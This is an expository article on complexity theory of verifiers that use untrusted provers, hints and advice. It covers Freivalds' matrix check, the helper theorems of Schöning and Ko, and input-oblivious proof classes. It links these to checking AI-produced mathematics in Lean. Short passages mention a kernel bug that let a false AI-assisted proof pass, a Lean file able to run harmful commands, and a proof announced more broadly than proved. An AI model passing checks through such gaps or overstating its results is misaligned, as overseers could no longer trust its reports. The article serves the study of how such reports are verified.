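# What complexity theory says about verifiers given untrusted advice

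## Verifiers, provers and what counts as a gain

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources a machine needs to solve them. Part of the field concerns computations shared between a verifier and a prover. The verifier has limited computing power and must reach the right answer, and its own steps can be trusted. The prover is more powerful, with unlimited computing power in many models, and supplies hints or proofs, but it may lie. Researchers study what the verifier can compute with the prover's help that it could not compute alone.

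A hint here is any string that the prover gives the verifier about a particular question, with no guarantee that it is correct. Someone who rents computing time from an unknown firm receives such hints, and so does a person who has to judge the work of an AI system that outperforms every available checker. Many of the models are decades older than such AI systems. Where they apply to these systems, it is because they rest on very few assumptions about the nature of the prover.

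### Completeness, soundness and repetition

The prover makes a claim, for example that a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers below a million, and sends something to support it. The verifier reads what it receives, may toss coins or ask the prover questions (asking questions makes the exchange an interactive proof), and then accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure needs completeness, which means that an honest prover gets a true claim accepted with high probability. It also needs soundness, which means that no prover gets a false claim accepted, except with a small probability called the soundness error.

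Soundness must hold for every false claim and every prover strategy, even when the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's whole program. The prover doesn't know the outcomes of coin tosses the verifier has yet to make, and the soundness error is a probability over those tosses alone. The verifier therefore doesn't need to estimate how honest or clever the prover is.

The verifier is protected only against accepting false claims. It will still reject a true claim if the prover sends rubbish or nothing at all, so a rejection shows only that the claim was not proved. Establishing that a claim is false requires a proof system for the opposite claim.

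A check with a soundness error of one half is still useful, because repeating it reduces the error. Suppose one run has soundness error q. The verifier runs the check k times, with fresh coin tosses each time, and accepts only if every run accepts. Whatever happened in the earlier runs, the next run accepts a false claim with probability at most q, so all k runs accept it with probability at most q^k. With q = 1/2, ten runs reduce the error to at most 1 in 1,024, and twenty runs reduce it to at most 1 in 1,048,576.

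Repetition can make the verifier more likely to reject an honest prover's true claim, though. If a true claim passes one run with probability 0.99, it passes twenty in a row with probability of only about 0.82. The verifier can instead count the accepting runs and compare the total with a threshold between the totals expected for true and false claims. Both kinds of error then shrink exponentially as k grows. The check in the next example never rejects a true claim, so it does not need such a threshold.

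### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the standard small example in 1977. The verifier has two n × n matrices, A and B, and needs their product AB. The prover sends a matrix C and claims that AB = C. Computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n = 1000.

Freivalds' verifier does not multiply A by B at all:

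1. It picks a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin.
2. It multiplies B by r, which gives another column, and then multiplies A by that column. The result is ABr.
3. It multiplies C by r and accepts if Cr = ABr.

One check multiplies a matrix by a column three times. Each of these steps takes n² multiplications, so for n = 1000 the check takes about 3 million. If C is correct, the two columns always agree and the verifier always accepts.

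Now suppose C is wrong. Then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The verifier accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. That entry equals d·t + s, where t is the jth entry of r and s is the sum of the terms from the other entries of r. Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for t last. By then s is fixed, and d·t + s cannot be zero for both t = 0 and t = 1, because the two values differ by d. At least one outcome of the last toss therefore exposes the error, so the soundness error is at most 1/2.

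That bound is exact in some cases. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true product has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 7). If a prover claims the rows are (3, 2) and (5, 6), the claim passes the test when r = (1, 1), since both sides equal (5, 11), and when r = (0, 0). It fails for the other two choices of r.

Twenty checks take about 60 million multiplications, a seventeenth of the number in the direct computation, and leave an error probability of at most 2^-20, roughly one in a million. A single check can achieve the same bound, with arithmetic on larger numbers, if the verifier draws the entries of r from the whole numbers between 0 and 1,048,575 instead of from 0 and 1. The error then goes undetected for at most one of the 2^20 possible values of t.

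The verifier has to choose r after the prover has sent C. A prover that knew r beforehand could alter C so that the errors cancel in Cr, and it would pass every time.

### The classes of problems

Complexity theorists group yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources that suffice to answer them. Most of what follows needs only seven classes. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n⁵, and theorists consider a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time.

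- P contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime.
- BPP contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins and err with probability at most 1/3, such as whether two algebraic expressions always agree, which it can test by substituting random numbers.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a witness, a string that proves the claim and can be checked quickly, such as whether some 300 users of Facebook are all friends with each other.
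- coNP is the mirror image, in which the no-answers have witnesses, and an example is whether Facebook is free of such groups of 300.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and as much time as it likes, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game of polynomial length.
- EXP allows time of 2 to the power of a polynomial, which is enough to find out whether a given program stops within N steps when the question states N in ordinary digits.
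- NEXP relates to EXP as NP does to P, with witnesses that may be exponentially long, and an example is whether three colours suffice to colour a network of 2^n points, described by a short program, so that no two linked points match.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) uses the Facebook example to explain why NP matters. The witness is a list of 300 names. A laptop can check it in an instant by looking up all 44,850 pairs of names. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

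P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both of those lie inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXP, which lies inside NEXP. BPP contains P and lies inside PSPACE, but no one has shown that BPP contains NP or that NP contains BPP. Most researchers expect P and BPP to be equal, which would mean that coin tosses speed up computation by at most a polynomial factor.

Few of these inclusions have been proved strict. A machine with exponential time can solve problems that no machine can solve in polynomial time, so P differs from EXP, and a similar argument separates NP from NEXP. At least one of the inclusions from P through NP and PSPACE to EXP must therefore be strict, but nobody knows which. Theorists believe that PSPACE and NEXP differ, as *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) points out, but they have no proof. Nobody has even ruled out that BPP equals NEXP, which would mean that coin tosses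 could replace exponentially long witnesses.

The many mathematical results that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 bear more on neighbouring problems than on these questions. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic cousin of P ≠ NP. They also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had used for decades to argue that other problems are hard. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula that is an AND of ORs, with three terms in each OR, has a satisfying assignment. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. The new algorithm beats every such bound but still falls well short of polynomial time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that it does not improve on the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which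 still take roughly 2^n steps. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

### Oracles

An oracle is a function that a machine can query without access to how the function produces its answers. The machine receives each answer in a single step. A laboratory test fits this description, and so does a human judge whose verdicts nobody can reduce to a formula.

Theorists also use oracles to test proof methods. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party gets access to the same arbitrary oracle. Many classical arguments relativize because they only simulate machines step by step, without analyzing their internal workings. Such arguments cannot settle P versus NP, because some oracles make the two classes equal and others make them different. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give this barrier as an example of a formal limit on a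 technique. If part of what a verifier needs to know is available only through an oracle, the verifier can rely only on theorems that relativize, and some of the best-known theorems about provers do not.

### What counts as a gain

A form of untrusted help gives a strict gain if it lets the verifier decide problems that the verifier cannot decide alone with the same resources. To establish a strict gain, a theorist has to give a complete and sound procedure for some problem and prove that the verifier cannot decide that problem alone. The procedure is often easy to give, but the proof has to rule out every algorithm that the verifier could run, including those nobody has thought of.

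In the example of the 300 friends, checking a witness is trivial, so the procedure exists. But whether the witness gives a polynomial-time verifier a strict gain depends on whether P equals NP. If P equals NP, the verifier could have answered without the prover. For a verifier that tosses coins, the corresponding assumption is that NP is not contained in BPP. Much of the theory of gains is conditional in this way, and the fate of the exponential time hypothesis shows that such conditions can fail.

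Matrix products were in a similar position until November 2026. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that suffices for multiplying two n × n matrices, up to arbitrarily small margins. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists the records for ω: 3 for the schoolbook method, about 2.807 from 1969, 2.376 by 1990, 2.3712 in August 2026, and 2.25 in October, when OpenAI published a new algorithm over the complex numbers. Many experts expected the true value to be 2. Had they been right, Freivalds' check, which takes on the order of n² steps, would have saved less than any fixed power of n compared with multiplying the matrices.

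OpenAI's models proved that ω is exactly 9/4. For large matrices, a verifier given the prover's C therefore does provably less arithmetic than any verifier that has to compute the product with additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Aaronson (2026) admits in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

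According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the manuscript also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every size n, even if additions are not counted. At n = 1000 that is about 2.8 million, slightly less than the 3 million needed for a single check, so the theorem guarantees a saving only from about n = 1300. Checking still saves work in practice at n = 1000, since every known multiplication method needs far more operations than the lower bound, but that saving depends on the algorithms now known and not on a proof that better ones are impossible.

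Help can save resources other than time, such as queries, the questions that the verifier puts to an oracle. Suppose the verifier must decide whether a list of a million entries contains a 1, where each query reads one entry. Without help, it has to read about half the list, even if it may toss coins and err one time in three, because a single 1 could be anywhere. With a hint that gives the position of a 1, it only has to read that entry. This gain is strict and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Gains in queries are generally much easier to prove than gains in time, because one only has to count what the verifier has not yet seen.

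The third resource is data samples, examples drawn at random from a source the verifier does not control. Suppose the prover offers a rule for telling diseased from healthy tissue in scans. The verifier needs about 740 labelled scans to estimate the rule's error rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. This number holds however complicated the rule is, provided the verifier draws the scans after the prover has fixed the rule. Finding a good rule from scratch may take many more scans, and the number grows with the variety of rules the verifier has to consider. However, the 740 scans only measure how good the offered rule is, and it is harder to check whether a better one exists.

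Any arrangement of this kind raises two questions. The first is when a verifier with bounded resources gains from a prover it does not trust, by how much, and on what assumptions. The second is whether the same gain gives the prover power over the verifier. In Freivalds' check the prover has little choice, because a pair of matrices has only one product, which the prover either delivers or doesn't. In the group-of-friends example, Facebook may contain thousands of groups of 300 mutual friends, any of which proves the claim, and the prover picks the one that the verifier sees. This choice is harmless if the verifier only wants to know whether such a group exists. If the verifier then uses the names, the prover has a manipulation channel, a way for its own choices, rather than the truth of the claim, to change what the verifier does.

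## Hints that can save time but cannot change the answer

A prover has very little power over a verifier if its hints can affect only how long the verifier takes. In 1985 Uwe Schöning defined machines that use hints in this limited way. *Relativized Helping Operators* (Cintioli, 2005) describes the setting he had in mind, in which a machine working on a problem can consult a human operator who answers from knowledge, experience and intuition. Good answers should speed the machine up, but neither bad answers nor a new operator should change its output.

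Schöning modelled the operator as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions. A machine is robust if it always halts and its output on each input is the same whichever oracle it uses, even one that always answers "no". An oracle helps a robust machine if the machine finishes in polynomial time on every input when using that oracle, even if it takes longer with others.

### Factoring and satisfiability

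Suppose a verifier must decide whether a whole number N has a factor between 2 and k. It asks the prover for the complete list of N's prime factors, tests every entry for primality, which takes polynomial time, and multiplies the entries together. If all of them are prime and the product is N, the list must be right, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes. The verifier then answers yes if the smallest entry is at most k and no otherwise. If the list fails a test, the verifier discards it and itself tries every divisor from 2 to k.

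Take N = 1,001 and k = 10. The true list is 7, 11, 13, so the answer is yes, because 7 is less than 10. A dishonest prover could try to make the verifier answer no by sending 13 and 77, which have the right product and are both larger than 10. The verifier rejects this list because 77 is not prime, then starts dividing and reaches 7 on the sixth attempt. The false list delays the verifier but does not change its answer.

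For large numbers, the list can save an enormous amount of time. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number, in a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. An ordinary computer can check their two factors in less than a second. Nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers, so the list appears to help the verifier answer a question that it could not answer alone in polynomial time.

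Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A satisfying assignment proves a yes, and the verifier can check it quickly. But if the prover reports that no such assignment exists, that report alone gives the verifier nothing to check. Trying all of the roughly 10^18 assignments for a formula with 60 variables would take more than 36 years at a billion per second. Some unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations, but if all of them did, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

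Two years after Schöning's paper, Ker-I Ko weakened the definition to cover such problems. A one-sided helper has to make the robust machine fast only on inputs whose answer is yes. On other inputs, the machine must still answer correctly but may take as long as it needs. In *Revisiting a result of Ko*, Cintioli and Silvestri (1997) explain the change by saying that two-sided help is interesting only for problems in both NP and coNP but outside P, a domain they call narrow and little known.

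### The theorems of Schöning and Ko

Write P_help(NP) for the class of problems that robust machines solve with the help of an oracle from NP, and P_1-help(NP) for the class they solve with one-sided help from such an oracle. The two characterizations are:

- P_help(NP) = NP ∩ coNP (Schöning)
- P_1-help(NP) = NP (Ko)

To show that one-sided help covers all of NP, take any problem in NP and suppose that its witnesses have m bits. The robust machine works as follows:

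1. It builds a string bit by bit. When it has the beginning u, it queries the oracle: "Is there a witness that begins with u followed by 1?" It appends 1 if the reply is yes and 0 if the reply is no.
2. After m queries it checks whether the finished string is a witness. If so, it accepts.
3. Otherwise it goes through all 2^m strings. It accepts if it finds a witness and rejects if there is none.

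The machine accepts only after verifying a witness and rejects only after ruling out every candidate, so no oracle can change its answer. If a witness exists, an oracle that always answers correctly leads the machine to one with m queries and a single check. That oracle is in NP, since any witness that begins with the queried prefix proves a "yes" answer.

The formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z) AND (NOT y OR NOT z) has exactly two satisfying assignments, 101 and 010, where the bits give x, y and z in order and 1 means true. If the oracle is truthful, it replies yes, no, yes, and the machine builds 101. If the oracle lies only in its second reply, the machine builds 110, which fails the check, and its exhaustive search then finds 010 on the third attempt. If the oracle lies only in its first reply, the machine builds 010 without needing the search. Since 010 is also a valid witness, the lie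 changes which assignment the machine finds but not its answer.

For a problem in both NP and coNP, every input has a witness for the correct answer. The machine can therefore search for a string whose first bit gives the answer and whose remaining bits prove it. With a truthful oracle, it finishes in polynomial time on every input. For factoring, the extra bit is unnecessary because the list of prime factors proves whichever answer is correct.

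Helpers cannot take the machine any further. If some helper lets a robust machine accept every yes-input within a polynomial number of steps, the problem is in NP. The helper's replies during such a run are a witness, because anyone can run the machine again with those replies and watch it accept. A cheat could invent replies, as long as the same query always gets the same reply. But the invented replies are then those of some other oracle, and a robust machine never accepts a no-input, whatever oracle it has. If the helper also makes the machine fast on no-inputs, the replies from rejecting runs prove the answer no in the same way, so the problem is also in coNP.

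This argument holds however powerful the helper is. Even an oracle for PSPACE, or one that answers questions no computer can answer, cannot take a robust machine beyond NP, because the machine can only use help that can be reduced to a short, checkable record. An extremely capable prover therefore helps no more here than one that can find witnesses. Whether either kind of help gives a strict gain over P is an open question. Two-sided help does if P differs from NP ∩ coNP, and one-sided help does if P differs from NP.

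An honest helper can sometimes be weaker than an NP oracle. Cintioli and Silvestri consider UP ∩ coUP, the class of problems for which every input has exactly one witness for the correct answer. They prove that helpers from this class can help with every problem in it and no others, whether the help is one-sided or two-sided. Factoring is in this class if the prover must list the prime factors in increasing order. When an input has several witnesses, the helper must choose one and answer consistently with it, which may be harder than the problem itself. Cintioli reports that, relative to some oracles, helpers from NP ∩ coNP cannot help with every problem in NP ∩ coNP.

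The theorems of Schöning and Ko relativize. In the relativized version, the machine has a trusted oracle and an untrusted one that may reply with anything, and the machine is robust if the untrusted oracle cannot change its output. The trusted oracle could be a laboratory test. A chemist who can confirm a compound's properties only by testing it can still use an untrusted source's suggestions about which compounds to test. The theorems then apply with NP and coNP defined relative to the test.

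### When the helper lies

Robustness does not limit the running time when the helper lies. With an honest helper, the machine needs 100 queries and one check to find a 100-bit witness. One false reply can leave it with about 10^30 strings to try, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.

A verifier that limits the time it spends on the hint and then falls back on its best method is hardly worse off than it would be without a prover. For large 3-SAT formulas, the deterministic version of Schöning's algorithm is a better fallback than exhaustive search, though it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

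If a verifier with a one-sided helper reaches a deadline during the fallback, it cannot tell whether the claim is false or the helper lied. A prover can therefore control which answers the verifier reaches in time by giving good hints on some questions and bad ones on others, though it cannot make any of those answers wrong.

### From helpers to proof systems

Arvind, Köbler and Schuler (1994), in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, describe robust machines as a forerunner of interactive proofs. The connection appears once the machine may toss coins and must always finish in polynomial time, which rules out the exhaustive search. A problem is in the class BPP_1-help(A) if some machine of this kind satisfies two conditions:

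- On every yes-input, the machine with oracle A accepts with probability at least 3/4.
- On every no-input, the machine accepts with probability less than 1/4, whatever its oracle.

These conditions are the same as completeness and soundness. The machine may now reject a true claim if its oracle is unhelpful, so the oracle can affect the answer as well as the running time.

Arvind and colleagues state the equation BPP_1-help(A) = MIP[A] and credit it to Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser. MIP[A] is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with several separated provers, where the honest provers need only polynomial time and access to A. An oracle behaves like separated provers because its reply to a query is fixed and cannot depend on earlier queries. A single prover could adapt its answers to the questions it has already heard. Separated provers could too, but the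 verifier can ask one prover a question it has already asked another and compare the answers.

Deterministic robust machines with one-sided help reach only NP, while the probabilistic version reaches all of NEXP if A may be any oracle. The probabilistic machine has no fallback and always runs in polynomial time, but it has a small probability of error.

### Computer-checked mathematics as untrusted help

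In 2026 AI systems began giving mathematicians hints that closely fit Ko's model. One of these systems disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere is invertible, so no two points have the same image.

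Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it in full. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

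- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Expanding the determinant gives −2 at every point, yet (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates come out as zero in the same way.

Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Tao observes that the determinant of a degree-seven map could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must vanish, while a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. Anyone can check the map without knowing how reliable Fable is. The check is also one-sided, because a failed map would have left the conjecture open, as it still is in two dimensions.

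Most theorems have no witness this short, but a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can serve instead. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step of the proof. Whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most m characters is a question in NP, with the proof as the witness. The prover may also send a proof of the statement's negation, so it can settle a question whenever either proof is short enough to write down.

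Kevin Buzzard's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena Project, 2026) describes how little a human may need to read. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page argument in which OpenAI's model Sol answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the corresponding rule holds for group schemes, the analogues of groups in algebraic geometry, and Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard refused to read the argument and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later the colleague reported that Fable had written one, 1,076 lines long.

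Buzzard accepted the result in less than five minutes. He checked that the theorem used only concepts from mathlib (Lean's standard library) and asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. Before compiling it, he scanned the file for commands that might delete the contents of his hard drive, since a Lean file is a program and can run such commands. The theorems about robust machines assume that a hint is only data, so a verifier that executes its hints also needs a sandbox.

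The prover does most of the work of making a proof checkable. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Lance Fortnow, on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026), suspects that it is very large in complexity theory, which would explain why so few of the field's theorems exist in Lean. AI systems can write formal proofs even when the factor is large. With a human steering it, Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks to formalize OpenAI's counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Buzzard points out that mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years.

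The kernel itself has to be correct, and in July 2026 it had a bug. Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and that it passed the check only because of this bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk, though both checkers can have bugs.

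Even with a perfect kernel, humans must judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes this as the one thing that a proof assistant cannot guarantee. If a prover's file contained its own definition of "group scheme", the kernel might accept a true theorem about something else. Buzzard prevents this by insisting on concepts from mathlib. A tool called comparator also helps by checking a proof against a statement in a separate file, so that the reader does not have to trust the prover's code. The *Lean Language Reference* (2026) recommends it for "possibly dishonest proofs".

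A formal statement can be correct and still differ from the one a reader has in mind. Erdős conjectured that, for some constant C, n points in the plane never have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance exactly one. A Lean proof on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, shows that no constant C works, which refutes the conjecture. OpenAI's construction gives a stronger result, with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Both could appear under the headline "Lean proof that the unit distance conjecture is false". The Reservoir page describes its theorem as the weaker of the two, but a reader who checked only that the proof compiles would not know this.

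An announcement can claim more than the proof establishes. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. Lean's check covers only the published theorem, which The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found to be narrower than what the company had announced.

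Checking the translation into Lean still takes some reading, but not much. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with a file that lists the name, location and axioms of each main formal theorem. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a person checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

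## Advice fixed before the question is known

Each hint so far was made for one question, but much real help is prepared before the question is known. A software company writes a program before it knows what its customers will compute, and the developer of a neural network fixes its weights before any user types a query. Complexity theorists model such help as advice, a string that may depend on the length n of the question but not on the question itself, so one string must serve all 2^n questions of that length.

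### Trusted advice

The class P/poly contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time if it receives, for each question length n, a trusted advice string of polynomial length. Equivalently, a problem is in P/poly if, for each n, some polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates answers every question of length n. The advice string can describe this circuit.

The definition sets no limit on how hard the advice is to find, so P/poly contains problems that no computer can solve. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the string of n ones represents the question of whether program number n ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer all such questions. But there is only one question of each length, so a single bit of advice is enough to answer it. If someone flips that bit, the machine gives the wrong answer, and there is no general way to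 detect the error.

Advice strings are too short for most problems. There are 1,048,576 questions of 20 bits, so a yes-or-no problem can assign answers to them in 2^1,048,576 ways. Advice of 10,000 bits can distinguish only 2^10,000 of these.

A machine with trusted advice only has to be right when the advice is right. In *Even Quantum Advice is Unlikely to Solve PP*, Yirka (2025) contrasts this with NP, where the verifier must reject a false claim whatever proof it receives. In *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly*, Goldreich and Meir (2014) consider two ways to restrict P/poly. The first requires that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the advice from the input length n, which leaves only P because the verifier could run that algorithm itself. The second, more interesting restriction requires that the verifier can check the advice, even if it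 could never have found that advice itself.

### Advice that cannot mislead

Theorists have defined several classes of this kind. The main ones are:

- ONP (input-oblivious NP). A polynomial-time verifier receives a question x and a string w. For each n, there is one string that makes it accept every question of length n whose answer is yes. If the answer is no, it rejects, whatever w is.
- YP. A polynomial-time verifier outputs yes, no or "don't know". For each n, there is one string with which it answers every question of length n correctly. With any other string it may say "don't know", but it never gives a wrong answer.
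- OIP (input-oblivious interactive proofs). The verifier first talks to the prover when both know only n. It then loses contact with the prover, receives x and decides. For each n, some prover strategy gets every true claim accepted with probability at least 2/3, and no strategy gets a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3.

Goldreich and Meir introduced OIP and credit ONP to Lance Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams (2009). Aaronson had already defined YP in 2007, in *The Learnability of Quantum States*, and named it "Yoda Polynomial-Time" after the *Star Wars* sage, whose messages are highly generic. He also introduced the term "untrusted advice". YP is the intersection of ONP and coONP, its counterpart for no-answers, because the prover can send one string that proves all the yes-answers and another that proves all the no-answers.

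These definitions require only the honest prover to choose its advice without knowing the question, which makes it harder for that prover to help. Soundness must hold for every question paired with every string, including the string a dishonest prover would choose if it knew the question in advance. The verifier is therefore protected even if the question isn't secret.

Testing whether a number is composite is an example. The Miller–Rabin test takes an odd number N and a second number, the base, and either proves N composite or is inconclusive. For any odd composite N, a random base gives a proof with probability at least 3/4, so 33 random bases all fail with probability at most 2^-66. There are fewer than 2^64 odd composites below 2^64, so some list of 33 bases works for all of them. Jonathan Sorenson and Jonathan Webster later proved that the twelve primes from 2 to 37 are enough. These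 twelve numbers are a universal witness, a single string that proves every true claim "N is composite" in this range.

A dishonest prover could send the base 2 twelve times. The verifier would then fail to recognize 2,047 (23 × 89) as composite, because 2,047 passes the test with base 2. It would fail the test with base 3. The prover can thus leave some true claims unproved but cannot make the verifier accept a prime as composite. Goldreich and Meir use the same counting argument to show that ONP contains RP, the class of problems with fast randomized tests that may reject an input whose answer is yes but never accept one whose answer is no.

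### When one witness serves every question

Every problem in ONP is in NP, and so is computable, because a universal witness is in particular a witness. It is also in P/poly, because a trusted source could supply the universal witness. ONP contains every sparse problem in NP, where sparse means having at most polynomially many yes-questions of each length. The honest prover lists one witness for each yes-question of a given length, and the verifier tries every entry on the question it receives.

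ONP is strictly larger than P if NE differs from E, which most researchers believe. Here E is the class of problems that a machine can solve in time 2^(cn) for some constant c, and NE is the class of problems whose yes-answers have witnesses that a machine can check in such time. To prove that ONP is larger, take a problem in NE but not in E, and replace each question with a row of ones whose length is the question read as a binary number. The row is exponentially longer than the original question, so time 2^(cn) becomes polynomial in its length, and the new problem is in NP but not in P. It has only one question of each length, so any witness for that question is universal, and the problem is in ONP.

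Aaronson similarly proves that YP differs from P if E differs from the overlap of NE and coNE. He also shows that YP would equal P if E were equal to NE^(NP^NP), a much larger class in which NE machines may consult an NP^NP oracle. The first advice string that works for all questions of length n depends only on n, so a machine with enough power could find it from n alone. If the two classes were equal, a polynomial-time verifier would have enough power to do this itself.

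What about all of NP? Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams proved that ONP = NP if and only if P/poly contains NP. One direction is immediate, since ONP lies inside P/poly. For the other, suppose that small circuits can decide satisfiability. Such circuits can also find a satisfying assignment bit by bit, as the robust machine for Ko's theorem does with its oracle. The untrusted advice is then a circuit that turns formulas into assignments:

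1. The prover sends a circuit C before it knows the formula.
2. The verifier receives a formula x and runs C on it.
3. The verifier accepts if the output C(x) satisfies x.

With a correct circuit, the verifier accepts every satisfiable formula. No circuit can make it accept an unsatisfiable formula, because no satisfying assignment exists. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and if the resulting formulas vary in length, the prover sends a circuit for each length. So if trusted advice could solve NP, untrusted advice could too. But as with one-sided helpers, the verifier can rely only on the yes-answers.

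Few researchers expect P/poly to contain NP. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that this containment would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes built on NP, to its second level. The theorem also turns a question about circuits into one about proofs, since finding one problem in NP without universal witnesses would show that NP has no polynomial-size circuits.

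The proof does not extend to every problem in both NP and P/poly, because it needs circuits that find witnesses, and for some problems deciding may be easier than finding a witness. Goldreich and Meir describe an oracle relative to which this is the case. The oracle computes a random function with n-bit outputs and enough inputs that only about n of the 2^n possible strings never occur as outputs. The problem is to decide whether a given string x occurs, and any input that produces x is a witness. For n = 100, trusted advice can list the hundred or so exceptions in about 10,000 bits. Untrusted advice would have to let the verifier find an input that produces each of the other 10^30 strings, and no advice of polynomial length can do that for a random function. Without such an oracle, it is open whether ONP equals NP ∩ P/poly.

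### Certifying a circuit in advance

If the verifier can question the prover beforehand, it can check the advice for all questions at once. Goldreich and Meir prove that OIP = IP ∩ P/poly, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Since IP equals PSPACE, a verifier that interacts with the prover can use untrusted advice for every PSPACE problem that has polynomial-size circuits.

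OIP lies inside P/poly. Repeating the conversation enough times brings the error probability for each question below 2^-n. There are 2^n questions, so the probability of an error on any of them is below 1. Some record of the conversation therefore gives the right answer to every question, and a trusted source could supply it as advice.

For the other direction, the prover sends a circuit C and claims that C answers every question of length n correctly. A machine can check this claim in polynomial memory by going through the 2^n questions one at a time, computing the right answer to each, comparing it with the output of C, and reusing the same memory for the next. The claim is therefore in PSPACE, so the prover can convince the verifier of it in an interactive proof. The verifier keeps C if the proof succeeds and otherwise keeps a circuit that always rejects.

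After that, the verifier can use the circuit on any number of questions without contacting the prover again, and it can rely on both the yes-answers and the no-answers. But the honest prover has to prove a statement about all 2^n questions and may need the power to solve PSPACE problems.

Sometimes the verifier needs only one message from the prover. Goldreich and Meir discuss OMA, in which the prover sends a string before the question is known and the verifier then tosses coins to check its answer. If P/poly contained EXP, every problem in EXP would be in OMA, because a circuit's outputs are fixed once the prover has sent it, so the circuit can replace several separated provers. The same holds for NEXP. So for NP, EXP and NEXP, if polynomial-size trusted advice could solve the whole class, untrusted advice could too.

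### Labelled test questions

Software buyers rarely get a proof that a program is right on every input, so they test it on examples. Aaronson describes a customer who buys a program but does not trust it, and asks whether there is a fixed set of benchmark inputs such that any program that works on them also works on most other inputs. His programs are quantum states, but the classical version shows the principle and needs only a short calculation.

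A trusted source draws m questions at random and lists them with their correct answers. This list is the verifier's trusted advice. The prover sends a circuit described by b bits, and the verifier uses the circuit only if it answers all m questions correctly.

Consider a circuit that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions. It passes all m tests with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^b circuits, so the probability that any bad circuit passes is less than 2^b · e^(−εm). To keep this below a chosen δ, it is enough that

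m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

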